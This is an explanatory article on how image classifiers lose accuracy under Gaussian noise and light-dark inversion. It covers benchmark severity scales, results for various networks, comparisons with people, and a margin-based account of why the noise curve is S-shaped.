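# How Image Classifiers Lose Accuracy Under Gaussian Noise and Polarity Inversion

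## What do the two tests do to an image?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and assigns it one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "stop sign". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which learn from thousands or millions of labelled examples. Such a network can label new pictures almost perfectly if they resemble its training pictures, but fail on the same pictures after a change that would hardly trouble a person. To measure this weakness, researchers alter a set of test images in a controlled way and count how many the network still labels correctly.

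Gaussian noise adds an independent random value from a normal distribution with mean zero to every pixel, which makes the image grainy. Polarity inversion swaps light and dark, which produces a photographic negative. Both are corruptions, meaning changes that are not tailored to the model and do not alter the correct label. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) distinguish corruptions from adversarial changes, which are small distortions that an attacker computes against one classifier. A corruption test measures average performance, while an adversarial test measures the worst case among small changes.

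### Images, networks and accuracy

A classifier receives an image as a list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), each between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). A grey image has one number per pixel, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. A grey image of 28 × 28 pixels has n = 784, and a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for large networks, has n = 150,528. Image files usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a program divides them by 255 when loading the image.

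Most convolutional networks then process the image in much the same way, which *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (Cavey, Dolan and Stock, 2020) describes for two small networks. A filter is a grid of weights, often 3 × 3 or 5 × 5. The network lays the filter over each patch of the image in turn, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds up the products. The result is a map of numbers, high where the patch matches the filter. A rectified linear unit then sets every negative number in the map to zero. Pooling layers shrink the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small block, and further filters process the maps that earlier filters produced. The last layer gives one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability.

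Test accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly, and clean accuracy is that share on unaltered images. The natural floor is the chance level, the accuracy of a classifier that guesses without looking at the image. Four datasets supply most of the test images:

- MNIST holds 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels each.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, from airplanes and birds to ships and trucks.
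- The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) holds about 52,000 photographs of 43 kinds of road sign.
- ImageNet, in its usual form, holds more than a million photographs in 1,000 fine-grained classes, over a hundred of them dog breeds.

With ten equally common classes, the chance level is 10%. GTSRB has 43 classes, and some signs are far more common than others. *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2017) puts the chance level for GTSRB at 3.76%. Picking each class with equal probability would give 2.3%, so the higher figure presumably comes from guessing the common signs more often.

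### Adding Gaussian noise

The noise test replaces an image x with

x′ = clip(x + δ), where δ ~ N(0, σ²I).

Here δ is a list of n random numbers, one for each entry of x. The notation N(0, σ²I) means that each number is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. About two thirds of the draws fall between −σ and +σ. In a colour image, the red, green and blue values of a pixel get separate draws, so the noise looks like coloured speckle. Clipping sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1, because an ordinary image file cannot store a value darker than black or brighter than white.

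The Gaussian noise test imitates a real camera fault. Cameras produce roughly this kind of noise in low light, and *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) also lists sensor heat as a cause.

A row of five pixels, ordered from dark to bright, illustrates both tests. The noise values are plausible draws for σ = 0.2.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
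|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, x | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Noise, δ | −0.15 | +0.22 | −0.08 | +0.11 | +0.19 |
| Sum, x + δ | −0.13 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 1.16 |
| After clipping | 0 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Inverted, 1 − x | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The noise would have lowered the darkest pixel from 0.02 to −0.13, but clipping set it to 0. The brightest pixel received noise of +0.19, but clipping limited its change to 0.03. The three pixels in between changed by the full amount of their noise.

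Clipping protects black and white pixels from noise in only one direction. A pixel at exactly 0 stays at 0 when the noise is negative, which is half the time, and gets brighter when the noise is positive. Over many draws its average value is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, which is 0.08 when σ = 0.2. White pixels darken by the same amount on average. Black areas become a speckled dark grey and white areas become duller, so the image loses contrast as well as smoothness. Strong noise also pushes mid-tones to the ends of the scale. At σ = 0.38, about 19% of mid-grey pixels become pure black or pure white, and at σ = 1.2 about two thirds do.

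Some experimenters design their tests so that clipping is rare. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, reduced each image to 30% of its contrast, so that all pixels lay between 0.35 and 0.65. They then added uniform noise, in which every value between −w and w is equally likely. No pixels clipped up to w = 0.35, but 17.2% did at w = 0.6 and 44.4% at w = 0.9. Because the images were already faint before the noise was added, these noise strengths are not equivalent to those in a full-contrast test, even after allowing for the different shape of the distribution.

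### Units and severity levels

Authors report noise strength in different units, so comparing results across papers requires conversion. A standard deviation (σ) of 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale is a variance of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 25.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. On the 0 to 1 scale, σ is the square root of the variance, or the 0 to 255 standard deviation divided by 255.

The noise levels look very different once converted to the 0 to 1 scale. *On Classification of Distorted Images* drew its σ from 0 to 4 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is at most 0.016. *Improving Image Classification Robustness through Selective CNN-Filters Fine-Tuning* (2019) used 5, 15 and 25, evidently on the same scale, or about 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10. *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks* (2020) worked directly on the 0 to 1 scale and used values from 0.004, about one grey level, to 1. Cavey and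 colleagues quote variances from 0.001 to 0.1, which would be standard deviations from 0.03 to 0.32. Their text uses "variance" and "standard deviation" almost interchangeably, but they describe 0.10 as an unusually large amount of noise, which fits a variance better.

The effect of a given σ also depends on whether the noise is added before or after the image is normalised. Most programs normalise an image before the network receives it, by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, both usually taken from the training pixels. In *ConwayNet*, a paper on a network design based on Conway's Game of Life, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) scale the image to the 0 to 1 range, add noise, clip, round to 8 bits, and then normalise. For MNIST they divide by 0.5, so noise with σ = 0.1 reaches the network as 0.2. Adding noise with σ = 0.2 after normalising would give a test of the same strength,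 but without the clipping.

Benchmarks limit this freedom. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built, applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five fixed strengths called severity levels. CIFAR-10-C is the companion set for CIFAR-10. The strengths are in the benchmark's code, which the software library yamle reproduces in adapted form. The strengths for Gaussian noise are as follows:

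| Severity level | ImageNet-C, σ | Same on 0–255 | CIFAR-10-C, σ | Same on 0–255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 20.4 | 0.04 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 30.6 | 0.06 | 15.3 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 45.9 | 0.08 | 20.4 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 66.3 | 0.09 | 23.0 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 96.9 | 0.10 | 25.5 |

The severity scales of CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C barely overlap. The strongest noise in CIFAR-10-C falls between levels 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C, so "severity 5" means little unless the reader knows the dataset. Verbal labels are just as ambiguous. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) calls σ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 mild, moderate and strong, but σ = 0.1 is the highest noise level in CIFAR-10-C.

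Cohen and Gilmore found the CIFAR-10-C range too gentle for their purpose, so they applied the ImageNet-C noise levels to small images and added four more, at σ = 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 and 1.20. At the highest level, the picture is close to pure noise and every network they tested approaches chance accuracy. This is because a white pixel stays pure white half the time and a black pixel turns pure white about one time in five.

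ImageNet-C images are stored as lightly compressed JPEG files, so the noisy ones also carry slight compression damage. *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), the official release, contains the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images already corrupted at each of the five levels, so everyone who uses those files tests on the same random draws. Researchers who generate their own noise get the same draws only if they use the same random seed.

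### Swapping light and dark

The inversion test replaces x with 1 − x. On the 0 to 255 scale the same operation is 255 − x, which is how *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification* (2021) applied it to MNIST. (That paper describes MNIST as black digits on white, while Cohen and Gilmore describe a black background. The files hold 0 for the background either way, and the disagreement is only about how to print a 0.)

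In the original row of the five-pixel table, the steps from each pixel to the next are +0.23, +0.25, +0.30 and +0.17. In the inverted row they are −0.23, −0.25, −0.30 and −0.17. Inversion keeps the position and height of every edge but reverses its direction, which can matter to a network whose rectified linear units pass positive values and block negative ones. In the noisy row the steps are +0.47, −0.05, +0.49 and +0.09, so the first has about doubled, the second has changed direction and the fourth has shrunk by about half.

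Yet inversion changes pixel values much more than noise does. The root-mean-square change over the five pixels was 0.12 for noise and 0.70 for inversion. Inversion changes a pixel with value x by |1 − 2x|, so mid-grey stays the same while black and white change by the full range. MNIST pixels are mostly near 0 or 1, so inverting a digit changes it about as much as Gaussian noise with σ close to 1 would without clipping. The inverted digit is still perfectly legible, so the size of the change in pixel values is a poor guide to how much it harms what a person can see.

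The more important difference between the tests is whether the original image can be recovered. Noise adds a random amount to each pixel value, and nobody can subtract those amounts without a record of them. Many originals could have produced the same noisy image, some far more probably than others, so a denoising program can estimate the original but cannot recover it with certainty. Clipping values that fall outside the allowed range discards more information. Inversion replaces each pixel value x with 1 − x, so inverting again restores the image exactly. This also holds for images stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, because 255 minus a whole number is a whole number and needs no rounding.

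An experimenter can also raise the noise level σ in small steps and plot accuracy against it, which gives a noise curve. Inversion is either on or off. Blending the image with its negative would create intermediate steps, but these would mostly test low contrast, since at the halfway point every pixel equals 0.5 and the image is a uniform grey. Because noise is random, Cavey and colleagues sampled their noisy test sets over 25 trials, whereas a deterministic alteration needs only one pass.

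### Partial inversion and inverted colour

Papers use "inversion" for at least three operations, and their results are not interchangeable. *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019), a set of corrupted MNIST digits, includes a corruption called "stripe", which inverts only a vertical band down the centre of the image. Full inversion, called "inverse", is among the 16 extra corruptions released alongside the main set of 15. The stripe alters fewer pixels than full inversion, but it creates new edges, which full inversion never does. Where the band meets the unchanged background, pixels with value 1 sit next to pixels with value 0, which produces two long vertical lines that are not part of any digit.

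Geirhos and colleagues tested a third operation, which they call opponent colour. They converted each image into a colour space with one channel for luminance (roughly, brightness) and two for colour, reversed the sign of the two colour channels, and converted back. Light parts stay light and dark parts stay dark, while each colour turns into its opposite. They found this a comparatively minor distortion for both people and networks, but we can't infer from it how either handles negatives, because a negative reverses luminance and opponent colour leaves it unchanged.

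Applying 1 − x to a colour photograph changes both brightness and hue. A red with red, green and blue values of (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) becomes a cyan, (0.1, 0.9, 0.9). An experimenter can separate the two effects by converting the images to grey first. Hosseini and colleagues tested GTSRB in both colour and grey.

### Does the correct label survive?

Accuracy on altered images is meaningful only if the original label is still correct and the image still contains enough evidence to support it. Heavy noise can remove that evidence. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a network's internal representation of images, leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because that much corruption often hides the object. To avoid the same problem, Mu and Gilmer inspected their corrupted digits and chose corruption strengths at which a person would still read the same number.

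Inversion hides nothing in an image, so the risk is that the negative belongs to a different class. This is rarely a problem for digits, since a negative 7 is still a 7. Colour carries meaning in traffic signs, so Hosseini and colleagues asked ten volunteers to match sign images to the 43 classes without telling them that some were negatives. Accuracy fell from 98.48% on the originals to 97.31% on the negatives for colour images, and from 98.00% to 96.41% for grey images. Ten people is a small group, and they chose from a fixed list with example pictures in front of them, which is easier than naming an unfamiliar sign unaided. But a classifier also chooses from a fixed list, so the comparison is reasonable.

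The same authors warn that inverting an ImageNet image may change its correct label, because many of the classes are closely related. Some, such as white wolf and timber wolf, differ largely in how light the animal is, and the negative of a white wolf shows a dark wolf. A network that answers "timber wolf" is marked wrong, though a person shown only the negative might well give the same answer.

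## How does accuracy fall as the noise grows?

As σ grows, accuracy typically stays close to its clean value at first, then falls steeply over a fairly narrow range of σ, and levels off near chance once the noise hides the picture. Many measured curves have this shape for undefended models, meaning models that had no noisy images in training and no other defence. But the σ at which the steep fall begins varies widely. In tests published in 2026, it was below 0.04 for one network and above 0.24 for another, although both networks label more than 97% of the same clean images correctly.

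### Nine networks on handwritten Tamil characters

Both of those networks appear in *uTHCD-C* (Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash, 2026), a corruption benchmark for handwritten Tamil characters. There are 156 character classes, so chance accuracy is about 0.64%. The benchmark applies Gaussian noise at strengths of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 60 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.24 on the 0 to 1 scale.

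The authors took nine networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained each one on Tamil characters with identical settings. During training they rotated images by up to 7 degrees, flipped some horizontally and varied the colours. They don't list added noise, so the results describe models that weren't trained on noisy images. They trained and tested each network five times, holding out a different fifth of the 90,950 images each time, and the table gives the means.

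| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at σ = 0.12 | Mean over all five strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 27.9 | 97.82% | 97.81% | 97.3% |
| Swin | 27.6 | 97.57% | 97.57% | 93.3% |
| VGG16-BN | 134.9 | 97.00% | 96.44% | 86.1% |
| SqueezeNet | 0.8 | 95.74% | 94.91% | 82.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 5.7 | 96.33% | 94.71% | 90.0% |
| EfficientNet | 4.2 | 97.77% | 84.69% | 71.5% |
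| RegNet | 5.2 | 97.73% | 68.35% | 59.3% |
| ShuffleNet | 0.5 | 97.27% | 11.16% | 25.7% |
| MnasNet | 1.1 | 97.11% | 0.66% | 0.8% |

Eight of the networks are convolutional, and the ninth, Swin, is a transformer, a design that directly relates distant parts of the image. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst networks is about 2 percentage points on clean images and 97 points at σ = 0.12, where MnasNet performs at chance.

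If accuracy never rises as the noise grows, the last column also limits what each network can have scored at the other four strengths. VGG16-BN fits the usual description: it loses about half a point up to σ = 0.12, and must then average about 70% over the two strongest levels. ConvNeXt must still be at about 95% or higher at σ = 0.24, so its steep fall lies outside the tested range. MnasNet's five accuracies add up to only about 4%, so it cannot have scored more than that even at σ = 0.04, and any flat start to its curve ends before the noise reaches ten grey levels.

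Some of the curves cross, so a ranking at one σ may not hold at others. VGG16-BN beats GoogLeNet by 1.7 points at σ = 0.12, but GoogLeNet averages 3.9 points higher over all five strengths, so GoogLeNet must lose less accuracy at the strongest levels.

MnasNet's extreme result reflects a weakness to noise rather than a broken model, since it kept 94.9% accuracy when the benchmark thinned the pen strokes and 93.2% when it warped the characters. Preethi and colleagues do not diagnose the cause. A small number of parameters cannot be the whole explanation, because SqueezeNet has fewer parameters than MnasNet and still scored 94.91% at σ = 0.12. RegNet and GoogLeNet are also about the same size, but their accuracies differ by 26 points.

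These noise levels are hard to compare with others because the noise was added to the original 64 × 64 images before they were enlarged to 224 × 224, the size the networks expect. Each noisy pixel became a patch about 3.5 pixels wide, so the networks received coarse blotches instead of fine grain. Level 2 of ImageNet-C also has σ = 0.12, but its noise varies from one input pixel to the next.

A flat curve under Gaussian noise also doesn't necessarily mean that a model will handle other kinds of noise well. Impulse noise corrupts a fraction of the pixels (3% to 25% here) and leaves the rest unchanged. ConvNeXt had the highest average accuracy of the nine models under impulse noise, at only 22.9%.

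### Large pretrained models under mild noise

A vision foundation model is a large general-purpose network that turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs can use for tasks such as classification. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (April 2026), Liu, Jiang and colleagues measured how mild noise affects two families of these models: CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, and DINOv2, which Meta trained on 142 million unlabeled images.

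The CLIP classifier picks the class whose name has the embedding closest to the image's embedding. It is called "zero-shot" because this requires no labelled training images. The DINOv2 classifier uses a single trained layer to convert the image's embedding into class scores. Both models are transformers, so their accuracies can be compared with those of convolutional networks but don't show how convolutional networks perform.

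| Classifier | Dataset | Classes | Clean accuracy | Mean accuracy, σ = 0.02 to 0.10 | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 1,000 | 68.4% | 66.0% | 2.4 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | ImageNet | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.7% | 0.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Food101 | 101 | 92.0% | 86.6% | 5.4 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | Food101 | 101 | 94.1% | 89.7% | 4.4 |

These seemingly small losses were measured under weak noise. Its maximum σ, 0.10, lies between levels 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C. The averages also don't show how the loss grows with σ. Liu and colleagues sampled five evenly spaced strengths, so if the loss never shrinks as σ rises, an average loss of 2.4 points could mean a loss of anywhere from 2.4 to 12 points at σ = 0.10.

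*SwordBench* tests the same CLIP model under stronger noise, with a small trained classifier on top. It covers only ten ImageNet classes, with 50 test images each. Gaussian noise visibly lowers accuracy from severity 3, which is σ = 0.18 in ImageNet-C, and the largest drop comes at severity 5. Shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of light at a camera sensor, visibly lowers accuracy only from severity 4. The two studies suggest that the accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 starts to fall more steeply somewhere between σ = 0.10 and 0.18. That range is rough because the studies used different classifiers and numbers of classes.

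To include convolutional networks, Liu and colleagues compared embeddings instead of accuracies. They measured the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of an image and its noisy versions. A radius of 0 means that noise leaves the embedding unchanged, and a radius of 1 means that the embeddings scatter in all directions. The CLIP transformers had smaller radii than CLIP convolutional networks of similar size under every corruption tested, including Gaussian noise. For each of the two classifiers in the table, accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew. A convolutional CLIP model would therefore probably lose more accuracy than a transformer of similar size, but Liu and colleagues did not measure that loss directly.

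### Fitting a formula to the curve

A formula for the whole curve would replace a long list of accuracies with a few numbers. In June 2026, Levene and Harris fitted such a formula to what they call robustness curves in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*. These curves show error, so they rise where accuracy falls.

To find the height of a robustness curve at a given σ, they add noise to the test data, compute the network's average error, and repeat this with fresh noise. They take the error level that 95% of the repetitions stay at or below, and divide it by the error on clean data. A height of 2 means noise has doubled the error. They do this for every σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

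The error in question is the mean squared error for networks that predict a quantity, and the Brier score for classifiers. For one image, the Brier score is

½ Σₖ (yₖ − pₖ)²,

where pₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The score is 0 for a certain and correct answer and 1 for a certain and wrong one. It can worsen long before accuracy does. Suppose that noise lowers the probability of the correct digit from 1.0 to 0.6 and gives the remaining 0.4 to one other digit. The score rises from 0 to 0.16, yet the predicted label is still right. A robustness curve may thus start to climb at a σ where the accuracy curve is still flat.

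Levene and Harris fit each robustness curve with a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve common in studies of growth:

f(σ) = d + (a − d) exp(−exp(−b(σ − c))).

The curve rises from a lower level d to an upper level a. It is steepest at σ = c, and b controls how abrupt the rise is. Unlike many S-shaped curves, it is lopsided, reaching its steepest point after about 37% of the total rise and then taking longer to level off. The authors also mark a "knee", where the curve bends most sharply before its steepest point, and treat everything below it as the flat start.

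For MNIST, one of the five datasets, the network is fully connected, so every unit in the first layer receives every pixel. It classified 97.9% of 1,000 clean test digits correctly, with a Brier score of 0.0137. With noise on every pixel, the error doubled at σ = 0.15, the knee was at 0.19 and the steepest point was at 0.40.

Levene and Harris multiply those values of σ by each pixel's standard deviation across the data, which cannot exceed 0.5 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Their σ = 0.40 is therefore at most 0.20 on the pixel scale, and a pixel that is black in every image gets no noise.

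The fit is very close overall, with an R² of 0.999 (1 would be perfect), but it is weakest at the flat start. The curve has height 1 at σ = 0 by definition, while the fitted formula gives about 0.63 there. Some of the data also have no flat start. For a network that diagnoses breast cancer from 30 measurements, the knee is at σ = 0 when the noise affects at least three quarters of the values, so the error climbs as soon as noise is added.

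The upper level of the MNIST curve is a Brier score of 0.43, about 31 times the clean error. A classifier that gave each digit a probability of 10% would score 0.45. This similarity does not prove that accuracy fell to chance, because a network that is confidently right on some images and confidently wrong on others can also score 0.43. The Gompertz fit supports the three-part description for error, but accuracy has to be measured separately.

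### People against networks

The first comparisons between people and networks under noise date from 2016 and 2017 and used networks that are now old. *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017) recounts that Dodge and Karam had tested ImageNet networks on several common distortions and found that noise and blur reduced accuracy the most. Dodge and Karam then tested both people and networks in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017). They used ten dog breeds, because related classes are hard to tell apart, and Gaussian noise with σ from 40 to 200 on the 0 to 255 scale (0.16 to 0.78 on the 0 to 1 scale). They chose this wide range because people in preliminary trials were still highly accurate at σ = 100 (0.39), which is slightly more than the strongest noise in ImageNet-C.

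Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) ran a more tightly controlled experiment in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*. Five people each judged 1,280 photographs in a laboratory. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patterned mask for another 200. The person then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as "dog", "car" or "bottle". The short exposure and the mask were meant to limit the brain's use of feedback, which the networks lacked. Three networks trained on ImageNet sorted photographs from the same pool into the same 16 categories.

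As in the group's 2018 study, the noise was uniform between −w and w, which gives a standard deviation of w/√3, and the grey photographs had only 30% of their normal contrast. Because of the low contrast, a given w lowered accuracy more than it would have with ordinary photographs.

| | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at w = 0.1 | w at which accuracy is near 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 80.50% | 75.13% | 0.35 |
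| VGG-16 | 89.91% | 44.02% | 0.10 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.70% | 34.02% | 0.08 |
| AlexNet | 70.00% | 19.29% | 0.06 |

VGG-16 was more accurate than people on images without noise, but far less accurate once a little noise was added. Lowering people's accuracy to about 46% took 3.5 times as much noise as it did for VGG-16 and almost six times as much as for AlexNet. At w = 0.35, a standard deviation of 0.20, all three networks were at chance, while people were still above it. VGG-16's accuracy on these faint images began to fall almost immediately, dropping roughly 10 points by w = 0.03.

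The experiment had only five observers, but the differences between them were small compared with the gap between them and the networks. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the design may have understated human ability, because it mixed all noise levels at random instead of letting people get used to one at a time. In a larger 2018 study, they collected 82,880 human trials over twelve kinds of distortion and replaced two of the networks with the deeper VGG-19 and ResNet-152. People were again much more accurate than the networks under uniform noise, although networks trained on this exact noise were more accurate than people.

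It is unclear whether people still have this advantage over undefended models from 2025 and 2026. The networks in the table date from 2012 to 2015, and some newer ones have much flatter curves. ConvNeXt lost 0.01 points on Tamil characters at σ = 0.12, and DINOv2 lost less than a point on ImageNet under mild noise. But the 2026 studies that measured those losses tested no people, and their images and tasks differ from those used to test people in 2017. Settling the question would require people and current models to sort the same noisy photographs into the same categories, at noise levels high enough to make both fail.

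### Which class do predictions collapse into?

When noise has reduced accuracy to near its lowest, networks favor one class instead of guessing evenly among them. In the 2017 experiment, at noise level w = 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92.32% of all images and GoogLeNet for 85.71%, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.50%. From w = 0.6 upward, AlexNet and GoogLeNet answered "bottle" for almost every image. In the 2018 study, ResNet-152 also answered "bottle" for nearly every image under strong uniform noise.

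Both studies summarised this bias with the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers that went to category i. Sixteen equally frequent answers give 4 bits, and a single repeated answer gives 0. AlexNet and GoogLeNet came close to 0 bits at high noise. People still spread their answers over the categories when they could no longer recognise much.

The classes the networks chose most often did not follow the class frequencies in ImageNet, although the most common training class would be the best guess without any evidence. These classes also changed with the distortion. ResNet-152 tended to choose "dog" or "bird" under phase noise, which scrambles the positions of the wave patterns that make up an image. Geirhos and colleagues suggested in 2017, but did not test, that networks treat the noise as part of the object's texture, whereas people see it as a layer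 in front of the object.

This collapse also explains the level at which accuracy stops falling. On a test set with equal numbers of images in 16 classes, a network that always answers "bottle" is right 6.25% of the time, which is chance level. On an unbalanced test set, the level depends on which class the network repeats. A network that labelled every image in GTSRB as the same rare road sign would score below chance, while one that repeated a common sign could score above it. MnasNet's 0.66% accuracy on Tamil characters is consistent with this kind of collapse, but accuracy alone cannot show whether a network is repeating one answer or guessing at random.

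### What moves the curve?

The Tamil benchmark gives the strongest evidence about how architecture affects noise tolerance, because all nine networks were trained on the same Tamil images with the same settings. The networks ranked in broadly the same order when tested on handwriting from writers not seen in training, although that test combined all ten corruptions. However, each network started from its own ImageNet weights, and the way those weights were learned may also affect noise tolerance. Network size has no consistent effect. Liu and colleagues found that larger CLIP models generally had less stable embeddings than smaller ones, while the larger of two DINOv2 models had more stable embeddings than the smaller.

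The effect of noise seems to depend on the type of image. GoogLeNet was tested in both the Tamil benchmark and the 2017 experiment, with very different results. On the 2017 experiment's photographs, it scored 34% at w = 0.1, where the noise, relative to the reduced contrast, is about as strong as σ = 0.19 on a full-contrast image. On Tamil characters, it must have averaged about 82% over σ = 0.16 and 0.24, even though it had to choose among 156 classes instead of 16. The comparison is imperfect because the photographs' low contrast was itself unfamiliar to the network.

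Noise sometimes lowers accuracy more on characters than on photographs, however. Cavey and colleagues tested one small convolutional network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, with the same noise for both. The MNIST network's accuracy fell from 97.4% to about 18%, and the CIFAR-10 network's from 86.9% to about 63%. They attribute the difference to the digits' plain background, which noise fills with specks, whereas photographs already have varied backgrounds. The two networks also had different structures, so the images may not account for the whole difference. The noise was probably σ = 0.22, which corresponds to the paper's stated variance of 0.05.

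In larger images, the same drop in accuracy should require stronger noise. An object in a 224 × 224 image covers 49 times as many pixels as the same object at 32 × 32. If each pixel's noise is independent, a network can average over more pixels, and the noise partly cancels. The benchmark settings are consistent with this, since ImageNet-C uses much stronger noise than CIFAR-10-C, but measuring the effect would require testing the same photographs and architecture at several resolutions. Enlarging an image after adding the noise, as in the Tamil benchmark, does not help in this way, because neighbouring pixels in the enlarged image share the same noise.

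More training data does not guarantee that accuracy falls more slowly as noise grows. CLIP was trained on almost three times as many images as DINOv2, yet when Liu and colleagues compared a model from each family with the same size and architecture, Gaussian noise shifted the CLIP embeddings further. The two families also differ in training method, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of data quantity. The nine networks trained on equal amounts of Tamil data also had dissimilar accuracy curves.

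**Number of classes.** On a balanced test set, chance accuracy falls as the number of classes grows, down to 0.1% for 1,000 classes. The number of classes affects the rest of the curve less directly. Both foundation models lost more accuracy on the 101 classes of Food101 than on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. How the classes are grouped can matter as much as how many there are. Mistaking one dog breed for another still counted as correct in the 16-category test, but it counted as an error in Dodge and Karam's test of ten breeds.

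## Why does the noise curve have this shape?

Accuracy stays high while the noise is weak relative to most images' margins, and falls steeply once the two are similar in size. An image's margin is its distance to the nearest point that the network misclassifies. For a linear classifier, an exact formula connects margin, noise and error. Trained networks follow this formula fairly closely while errors are rare, but not under strong noise.

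### One image and one flat boundary

A two-class linear classifier computes a score w·x + b, where w is a list of n weights and w·x is the sum of each pixel value times its weight. It predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The decision boundary, where the score is zero, is flat, so the points that the classifier gets wrong fill the whole region on one side of it, which is called a half-space.

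Suppose an image x has a positive score and this is the correct answer. Its margin is

d = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Noise δ moves the image across the boundary's direction by w·δ / ‖w‖. The rest of the noise moves the image parallel to the boundary, which cannot change the label. A weighted sum of independent normal values is also normal, and this one has variance

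σ²(w₁² + … + wₙ²) / ‖w‖² = σ².

The movement that matters is therefore a single random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The classifier makes a mistake when that number is below −d, so

error rate = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below t. For an image with d = 0.233, the formula gives these error rates:

| σ | d/σ | Error rate |
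|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.66 | 0.00016% |
| 0.1 | 2.33 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 1.17 | 12% |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 28% |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 39% |

The curve starts flat because normally distributed values rarely fall far from their mean. A value more than 4.66 standard deviations below the mean occurs about once in 630,000 draws. The error rises fastest at σ = d/√2, about 0.165 here, and then more slowly as it approaches 50%.

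A linear classifier's error curve has a flat start, a steep rise and a plateau. Levene and Harris attribute the flat start of their curves to noise too weak to push an input out of a region where the network is roughly linear. That may be true of their networks, but a flat start doesn't require it, because a linear classifier is linear everywhere.

### From one image to a test set

The error for a whole test set is the average of Φ(−d/σ) over its images. An image that the classifier already gets wrong counts as having a negative margin, so noise sometimes corrects it. Take a test set in which a third of the images have a margin of 0.1, a third 0.233 and a third 0.5:

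| σ | d = 0.1 | d = 0.233 | d = 0.5 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 5.6% |
| 0.2 | 30.9% | 12.2% | 0.6% | 14.6% |
| 0.4 | 40.1% | 28.0% | 10.6% | 26.2% |

At σ = 0.1, the images with the smallest margin account for 94% of the errors. The average rises earlier and more gradually than the values in the middle column, because errors begin at a different noise level in each of the three groups.

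Doubling every margin would double the σ at which a network falls to any given accuracy. It would not change clean accuracy, which depends only on which side of the boundary each image is on. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate on clean images and have very different noise curves. Differences in margin could explain much of the spread among the nine networks in the Tamil benchmark, although Preethi and colleagues did not measure margins.

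The flat start of a test set's noise curve depends on how many images lie very close to the boundary. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026), a theoretical paper on learning robust classifiers, defines the r-boundary volume as the probability that a sample from the data lies within distance r of the boundary. As a function of r, this volume is the distribution of margins, so it determines the noise curve in the linear case.

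If 10% of the images have margins spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 and the rest have much larger margins, weak noise causes an error rate of about 0.4σ, which is 0.4% at σ = 0.01 and 0.8% at σ = 0.02. The error then grows in proportion to σ from the start, as in the breast cancer network whose curve had no flat start.

### Why are mistakes so close to the clean image?

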